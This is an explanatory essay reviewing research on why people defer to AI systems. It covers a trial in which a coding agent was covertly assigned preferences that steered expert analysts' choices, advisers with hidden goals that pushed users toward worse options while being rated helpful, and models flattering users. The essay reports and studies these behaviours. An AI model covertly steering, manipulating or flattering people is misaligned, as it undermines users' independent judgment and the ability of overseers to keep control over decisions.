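The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has a reason to trust one. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation because it was usually wrong. The experiments do show that access to an answer changes when people think they know enough to respond. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would stop saying "I don't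 know" as readily with a model that is usually right. With such a model, answering more often could be an improvement.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The film questions had right answers, but experts often have to choose between equally defensible methods. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the coding agent in the trial.

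They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each acted as lead analyst for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The cooperative wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and its board had set the threshold at a 3–4% gain in productivity. The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour, then submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

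Along the way they faced four decisions about method, and the recommendation was a fifth. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | Compare how their productivity changed over time |
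| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

Both options were defensible each time, but they could lead to different conclusions. For example, if the service raised yields and costs by the same proportion, it would look useful when measured by yield per hectare but not by yield per dollar.

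For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes the agent's hidden instructions, which were to argue honestly for the assigned side, never falsify data, and change position if the data clearly contradicted it.

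On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50%, so the agent's influence was smaller than 86% suggests. If analysts follow the agent in a share f of decisions, they choose a given option with probability f when the agent favours it and 1 − f when it favours the other one. Reversing the coin therefore changes that probability by

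f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

This matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). Unless some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it, about seven in ten decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

The agent also changed opinions that analysts had already stated. When it disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. On 77% of the decisions, however, the agent presented its preference before the analyst took a position.

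Some of this may have been persuasion rather than deference. The trial can't fully separate the two, but KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which makes it hard to call those decisions independent judgments.

#### The final recommendation

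The evidence for an effect on the recommendation itself is weaker. The agent's assigned preference shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (p = 0.110). Each analyst made four decisions about method but only one recommendation, so the trial was less likely to detect an effect on recommendations.

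The agent may have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Its preferences on method, which were set by coin flip, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%. Herdagdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, an organisation that lets an agent choose the method and has a person decide the conclusion keeps less control than it thinks.

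The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which guards against choosing tests to suit the results, but only after the first 17 analysts had started. The late registration probably matters little for the 72-point effect because the effect is so large. They also don't seem to have tailored the plan to the recommendation, since the registered test of it was not statistically significant.

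#### What the agent improved

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. An analyst who avoided the agent to protect her independence would therefore have been much more likely to make a serious mistake.

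This makes the agent's influence harder to detect. A reviewer who checks the agent-assisted analyses for mistakes will seldom find any, and KIberblick points out that such a review can't reveal a one-sided choice between two acceptable methods.

The trial may overstate what an ordinary agent does, because this one had instructions to favor certain options. It also covered a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Still, an agent without assigned preferences was not neutral either, and picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

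Shared preferences like these could create a false consensus if many teams use the same model. If analysts working alone would split evenly between two methods, two of them would agree half the time. If each instead follows the same agent's preference 86% of the time, they would agree in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases. A reader might take the second analyst's agreement as independent support, although much of it comes from the agent.

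### Does expertise help?

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice when they have a way to check it. Very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study did more than twice as well on wrong labels as inexperienced ones, though they still got most of them wrong. Iqbal (2026) describes a similar pattern with AI agents in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, where 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while using the same agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and completed less as a result.

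IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI did not reliably predict who would resist the agent on the coin-flip decisions. With 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also plausible that expertise doesn't help with these decisions, because an expert can find a bug by testing the code but can't test whether the cooperative should care more about land or money.

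A machine's errors may also harm highly skilled people's performance more than other people's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. A weaker reader who would have missed those cancers anyway does no worse when the software misses them too. Six readers are too few to show how common this is, but a group's average results can hide such declines.

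Training in how AI works doesn't fully protect people either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had taken such training.

### Do people notice the influence?

When explaining their choices, 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent, but 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. 52% rated their recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

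The 15% figure is weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence than it may seem. People who explain a statistical method normally give the reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it, and most of the analysts accurately recalled what they had decided. They may have known that the agent proposed an option and still believed they chose it on its merits. But they couldn't easily have known that they would probably have defended the opposite choice if the coin flip had gone the other way. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence.

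When the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who relied on such an account could conclude that the pilot had checked the other instruments, even though those instruments showed nothing wrong.

People also misjudge how much they are influenced when no computer is involved. The Transmitter reports an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

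Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues studied deliberate manipulation by AI advisers in an experiment published in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises it. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and some of those also used established influence tactics.

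The advisers with a hidden goal raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the ratings were nearly the same for the neutral adviser (87%) and one of the misaligned ones (86.5%). User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an adviser is steering people badly.

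### Right answers, judgment calls and single sessions

Experiments on tasks with right answers can show that following a machine did harm. They are less useful for measuring its influence in ordinary use, because a person who agrees with a correct machine may have reached the same answer alone. Assigning the agent's preferences by coin flip avoids this problem. The preferences had nothing to do with the merits of the options, so any matching beyond 50% must come from the agent's influence. But such a trial can't show whether that influence made the analysis worse, since both options were acceptable.

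In experiments with right answers, the share of wrong advice that people follow differs from the share of all decisions that go wrong because they followed it. The second share is the machine's error rate multiplied by the first. The flight aid gave wrong instructions for 6% of events and students followed 65% of those, so commission errors affected about 4% of events. If the aid had given a wrong instruction only once in 1,000 events, commission errors would have affected 0.1% of events even if students had followed every wrong instruction. That rate would be good for radio calls but might be too high for engine fires. The calculation leaves out the harm people do by rejecting correct advice.

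How often people follow a machine's errors probably depends on how many errors they meet. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, the Nottingham software on nearly half its cases, and the film model on nearly every question. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so users of a very reliable machine might follow its rare mistakes more readily than these participants did. The studies could also overstate how often people follow errors, because participants who know that no patient or passenger can be harmed may check less carefully than they would at work.

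Most of these experiments also lasted only one session, and people's behaviour changes as they get used to a machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They split the total effect of assistance at a given time, τ, into two parts:

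τ = δ + Δ

Here δ is the effect of assistance on people who receive it for the first time, and Δ is the further change that comes from having used it before. Suppose a tool helps doctors find four more cancers per 1,000 women when they first use it, but after a year they search less thoroughly and find five fewer than first-time users would. The total effect is then one fewer cancer found per 1,000 women, but a trial of first-time users would measure a gain of four.

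Δ can also be positive if people learn where the machine fails and check it there. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the two parts separately through trials in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times.

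## Why do people defer to machines?

People who use a machine for a long time may check it less or learn where to check it, depending partly on why they defer to it. Researchers have offered four main explanations for deference: people's attention shifts away from reliable automation, checking doesn't seem worth the effort, they lack the information to judge a proposal, or they trust the machine more than themselves. All four can be true of the same person, but they require different remedies. A clerk who never looks at a payment because she has five other jobs needs more time, while one who looks but sees only a risk score needs something to compare it with.

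### Attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or a low level for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

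After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, however, both groups caught the misses very efficiently. So a good opinion of the machine can't fully explain why people overlooked its misses. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, which suggests that steady performance can make people less watchful even when it is bad.

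Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. In the review's model, a person's attitudes and the machine's record affect how prone she is to complacency. When other tasks compete for her attention, she shifts it away from the raw data. She may then skip the gauges, look at them without taking in what they show, or notice that they contradict the machine and discount them. If nothing bad follows, she learns that checking was unnecessary and checks less the next time, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, because her trust drops and recovers slowly.

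This loop depends on the consequences the operator sees, so a machine error that does no visible harm reassures them as much as a correct result would.

The Nottingham mammography readers may have looked without taking things in, since their eyes rested on the missed cancers almost as often as when they worked alone. Discounting is harder to count as a lapse of attention, because a pilot who reads normal gauges and shuts down the engine anyway has paid attention and then weighed the evidence badly. A model that covers all three kinds of error is hard to refute, so its most useful prediction is the narrower one from 1993, that checking suffers most when people have other tasks.

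### The cost of checking

People may also skip a check because it isn't worth their time. Suppose an AI system processes expense claims and gets 2% of them wrong (p). A check takes a clerk five minutes (c) and finds half of the errors (d), and every error that gets through costs 120 minutes of work later (L). On average a check saves

p × d × L = 0.02 × 0.5 × 120 = 1.2 minutes

and costs five. It pays only if

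p > c / (d × L) = 5 / (0.5 × 120) ≈ 8.3%.

The calculation makes checking look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that correcting an error takes no time and that the clerk never "corrects" a claim that was right. At a 2% error rate, then, a clerk who approves everything saves her employer time.

This also offers another reading of the 1993 experiment. People with nothing else to do lose nothing by checking, but people who are also steering and managing fuel have to take attention away from those tasks. If they check less, they may be dividing their attention sensibly rather than failing to pay attention.

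But this calculation often fails to justify deferring. One reason is that the person who saves the time may not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose the error rate rises to 10%. A check then takes five minutes and saves six on average, so it is worth making. But if the clerk bears only ten of the 120 minutes lost to each error, and the people whose claims went wrong bear the rest, the check saves her only half a minute on average. She would break even only if the system got every claim wrong. Deferring therefore makes sense for her, even though it loses more time overall than it saves.

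Catastrophic errors change the result much more. If a missed error wastes 1,000 hours instead of two, checking saves time on average whenever the error rate is above one in 6,000. It is hard to show that a system's error rate is lower than that. Even with no errors, a trial would need about 18,000 cases to show it with 95% confidence. If the loss is a death, comparing averages is the wrong way to decide, because the minutes saved on other cases don't make up for it.

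An average error rate also may not show where the errors are. If all the errors fall in one tenth of the claims, such as those in foreign currencies, the error rate there is 20% and a check saves 12 minutes. A clerk who knows this should check those claims and approve the rest unchecked. But someone first has to find the pattern by checking a sample of all claims, and keep sampling in case it changes. A clerk who counts only the errors she catches today will undervalue this sampling.

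### What the supervisor doesn't know

Time and attention don't help a supervisor who has nothing to judge a proposal by. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she then does best to approve her subordinate's proposal, but only because they assume that the option an informed subordinate likes best always benefits the supervisor to some extent.

A manager who can't tell an AI system's good proposals from its bad ones is justified in approving them all only if she has reason to think they gain more than they lose overall. Faulty software's proposals may lose more. Suppose they gain a company $100 in 98% of cases and lose it $6,000 in the other 2%. Approving all of them loses $22 per case on average, so the manager would do better to reject everything.

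In the model, the subordinate also chooses which projects' payoffs to report to his superior before she decides. Aghion and Tirole call this information hard if she can verify it without effort and soft if she can't, in which case his report amounts to a suggestion.

AI agents often work in the same way. Suppose an agent surveys 20 suppliers, shortlists three and writes a one-page comparison for a manager, who can reject all three. If the agent left out the best supplier for the company because it gave more weight to price than to delivery times, the manager can't find that supplier by comparing the three carefully. She would have to ask for the full list, and a tidy summary gives her little reason to. The agent's statements about the suppliers are soft information unless she can open the original quotes.

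Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to the AI models that companies buy for decision support. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) adds that a system can gain influence without doing a larger share of the work, by framing the problem, setting the criteria or recommending when to stop. Such influence is hard for the person in charge to see. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, points out that someone can reject every suggestion an AI system makes and still end up working on different questions from the ones she started with.

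Asking the system to think again may not help much either. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after it was trained to follow its vendor's values. Across 20 business scenarios with two options each, the Llama version with this training was much less able than the one without it to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. These results suggest that a manager who wants the case for the other option may have to get it elsewhere. The experiments involved no managers, so they don't show how often people accept such recommendations.

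The timing of a superior's involvement also matters. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve the annual report or thesis if they wait until it is finished to get involved. A supervisor who first hears of an agent's project when the summary arrives is in the same position.

In their model, a superior may get better proposals by knowing less, because a human subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects if he expects her to overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that this could matter for AI systems that act strategically, but calls the implications speculative. If a program puts in the same effort however often people overrule it, its supervisor doesn't have this reason to stay uninformed.

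The supervisor may also have information that the machine lacks. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years, working with a system that has learned from millions of records. Software could decide which cases go to the doctor and which to the system. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such software must be able to identify where each is the better judge, and that it can't fully do this when the doctor relies on information it can't observe. So the doctor has to recognise some of the cases where she is the better judge herself, and she can't do that if she has stopped forming her own view.

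### Trust in the machine and in oneself

People who could judge a machine's proposal themselves may still accept it because they think the machine is more likely to be right. That belief may rest on the machine's record, or only on how confident and fluent it sounds. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined task, such as using a calculator to do a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning.

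*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with questions that invite a wrong first answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

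| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 out of 100) than people without it (65). Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

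The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people to answer wrongly. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions. If the whole fall came from the questions where they did, accuracy on those fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. As a rough estimate, consulting the chatbot when it was wrong turned about a quarter of answers from right to wrong, on balance. This assumes that people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, which may not be true.

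Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who would follow the chatbot. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer compared with people of average trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to accept one. In the second experiment, trust still predicted who followed the chatbot, but the intelligence score did not. These are correlations, and people may trust AI because it has served them well.

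Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3" to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Their experiments can't establish that, because they put a chatbot on the same page as a puzzle and recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Someone who worked out an answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having followed it. The term has still spread quickly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students' knowledge suffered with generative AI but not with calculators.

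Shaw and Nave suspect that fluent, confident wording encourages surrender, but they didn't vary the wording. Other research shows that a machine's manner can affect people regardless of what they believe about its accuracy. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Even those who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance rated both themselves and the computer's competence higher than people who got neutral feedback did. In a 2026 study, 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did. Users trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair". Flattery should strengthen deference mainly when the machine agrees with a mistake the user has already made.

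### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that something different would reduce deference.

| Explanation | Deference should fall if | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The person has fewer other tasks | People miss just as many errors when checking is their only job |
| Cost of checking | Checks become quicker, or the checker bears more of the loss | People skip a one-second check that could save them a large loss |
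| Information | The person sees evidence that the machine did not select | People follow wrong advice with contrary evidence in plain view |
| Trust | The machine expresses doubt, or people learn how well they do alone | People follow a machine that they consider less accurate than themselves |

Existing experiments favour different explanations because they set up different situations. The students with the faulty flight aid had accurate gauges, so they didn't lack information. They were also tracking a moving target, which fits the attention account. People who asked a chatbot about details in films had only their memories to check it against. Shaw and Nave's participants had a single task, and each question contained everything needed to answer it, so the likely reasons they deferred are the effort of thinking and trust in the chatbot.

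Their other two experiments help a little to separate these explanations. In the second, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. If people follow a chatbot to save effort, they should follow it more when time is short. But they accepted its wrong answers about equally often with the time limit (72%) and without it (75%), and they consulted it slightly less with the limit. The test is imperfect because consulting a chatbot also takes time and unanswered questions counted as wrong.

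In the third experiment, with 450 people, some got 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who got neither money nor feedback rejected 20.0%. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

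This result fits the cost explanation, because the money made errors more expensive. But feedback also shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes, which should reduce their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A better experiment would give some people only the money and others only the feedback. People with both still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they had few chances to learn, because the chatbot was available on only six questions and wrong on about three, and people consulted it only about half of the time.

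### Is deference a bias?

The word "bias" implies a departure from good judgment, but following a machine that turns out to be wrong doesn't prove that someone judged badly. Anyone who relies on an imperfect source will sometimes follow its mistakes, and a supervisor who sensibly checks one case in ten will miss most of the errors in the other nine. On this view, researchers who plant errors and count how many of them people catch have measured the harm from relying on the machine but not the benefits. The same objection applies to the word "complacency", which implies a fault in the operator's attitude when the operator may have made a reasonable judgment under uncertainty.

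Shaw and Nave's own figures give this view some support. In their first experiment, the chatbot was rigged to be wrong half of the time. Assuming it was right on the other half of the questions, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it, because its right answers helped them more than its wrong answers hurt. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice where a system is statistically superior.

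The case for calling deference a bias is strongest when people ignore evidence that is easy to get and that they consider better. Many of the students with the flight aid did this, as did nearly all the pilots with the false fire warning. Shaw and Nave's participants could have tested many wrong answers with one line of arithmetic. For example, if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. Trusting the machine may be better than working alone but still much worse than trusting it and checking its answers this way.

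Warnings don't reliably prevent deference, which is also more typical of a bias than of a calculated choice. In another 2026 study that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on disputed subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side even when researchers had warned them beforehand that the tool was biased. If they had chosen to rely on it because they thought it impartial, the warning should have led them to stop.

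Both descriptions are right about some cases, and the error rate alone can't show which applies. A researcher also has to know what the person could have checked, how long checking would have taken and what the person had reason to believe about the machine. If checking rises and falls with the error rate and the stakes, roughly in line with the arithmetic, "bias" is the wrong word. People in the third experiment moved in that direction when money and feedback gave them a reason to, but not far enough. With an assistant that was wrong half of the time, they averaged 63% correct, about the same as their 64% on a question without it.

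Deference that is reasonable in this sense may still be wrong by someone else's standard. The clerk with the expense claims is right about her own time, and telling her to be more vigilant wouldn't change how much of it a check takes up. Her employer could change that by giving her time for checks or by making them faster.

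## When does overriding a machine improve the result?

Making checks faster or allowing more time for them helps only if the person checking then decides well. An override can correct a machine's error or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The more accurate the machine is, the more right answers there are that a person could wrongly override.

### The break-even point

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an insurance claim is valid, and gets 950 right. A reviewer overturns 60% of its 50 errors, which corrects 30 cases. She also overturns 10% of its 950 correct answers, which spoils 95. Together they are right in

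950 + 30 − 95 = 885

cases, 65 fewer than the machine alone. She doesn't look like a bad reviewer, since she catches most errors and leaves nine in ten correct answers alone. But there are 19 correct answers for every error.

If the machine is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share c of its errors and a share f of its correct answers, she improves the result only if

(1 − a)·c > a·f, that is, f < c·(1 − a)/a.

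With a = 0.95, the fraction (1 − a)/a is one nineteenth, so her rate of false overturns must stay below one nineteenth of the rate at which she catches errors. She catches 60% of errors, so her limit is about 3.2%. If an update makes the machine right 99% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.6%, so a reviewer who improved results before the update can make them worse afterward without changing her habits.

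The same condition requires more than half of her overrides to be right. In the example, 30 of 125 were right. An employer that eventually learns who was right can check this without knowing the machine's accuracy.

In the example, all mistakes are equally bad. If catching an error prevents ten times as much harm as a false overturn causes, the limit rises to ten nineteenths of the catch rate, or about 32%, and the reviewer is worth having. Cancer screening may be like this, since a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary extra test. The calculation also leaves out the time spent checking.

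### Algorithm aversion

Someone who overturns too many correct answers may trust the machine less than its record justifies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past applicants had done there. Some began with 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's to earn a bonus of $1 for each of ten forecasts that came close.

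In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model beat the human forecasters. Yet people who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The team concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An employer could apply this by letting staff adjust a forecast within a narrow range, which also limits the harm from a bad adjustment.

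Aversion to algorithms is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and much of the evidence on automation bias also shows people deferring to machines. The type of task may partly explain why some studies find aversion and others find deference. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Even the best forecasting algorithm is often wrong, so its users see many mistakes.

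Expressing distrust in a machine is also different from correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair score, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

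When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair score by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. So the teachers corrected harsh scores less when they thought AI had given them, although they rated the AI as less able than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers saw the harsh AI as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

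### Letting an AI act and taking its advice

People can trust a machine too much in one role and too little in another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team worked with two AI agents at a time. In one type of question, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost points. The team could mute an agent for the rest of the game, but had to do so before the next question. In the other type, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw the agents' answers and decided on a final one.

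Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and that those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily. Only 9% of the mutes came at the best moment, and 73% came after it, when the agent might already have lost points.

When the players took advice, they instead leaned slightly towards their own answers. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and dropped their own correct answer for a wrong one from the AI 1.7% of the time. When one agent agreed with their wrong answer, they missed 64.5% of their chances to correct it, so a second AI opinion can make people stick to a mistake. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, players gave up more than 10% of their correct answers.

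### Do people and AI do better together?

These players and their agents did better together than either did alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

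The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding AI improved on people's performance when they were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person worsened the AI's performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The first two rows of the table come from one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
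|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Trivia questions with advice | 59% | 43% | 82% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the machine. The trivia players don't fit this pattern, since they gave fewer correct answers than a randomly chosen agent. They may have recognised correct answers they couldn't have come up with. They also had two agents to choose from, at least one of which was right on 78% of questions, and the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the players would have less to add to stronger ones.

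The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. The October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Human-AI teams again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The 2024 and 2026 estimates have overlapping margins of error and come from almost entirely different experiments, so they don't show that teams have got worse.

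Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include AI working alone, so the rest cannot show whether a person improves on the machine. The comparison is also slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because using the higher of two measured scores as the benchmark tends to favour whichever side was lucky in that experiment. The AI agents that chose the papers and extracted the numbers may also have made mistakes that the researchers missed, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage.

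In the 2026 data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the task may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Who overrides well?

Judges in many US courts see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and they can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such decisions in one city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

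It is hard to measure whether overrides improve the result because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The researchers got around this by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges. There were only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, but luck probably doesn't fully explain their success. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of this research in *Man and Machine*, the better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse judges tended to jail defendants with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of whether they will offend or miss their trial.

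Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. The model presumably followed the judges' general approach without their inconsistency from case to case. If so, many bad overrides come from reacting to irrelevant details, such as a defendant's manner, rather than from a wrong idea of who is dangerous.

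Judges can have good reason to override a risk score, however. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised trial of such scores in a real court, which used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and that their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges deciding without it. A later analysis found that the tool made more errors than the judges and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail.

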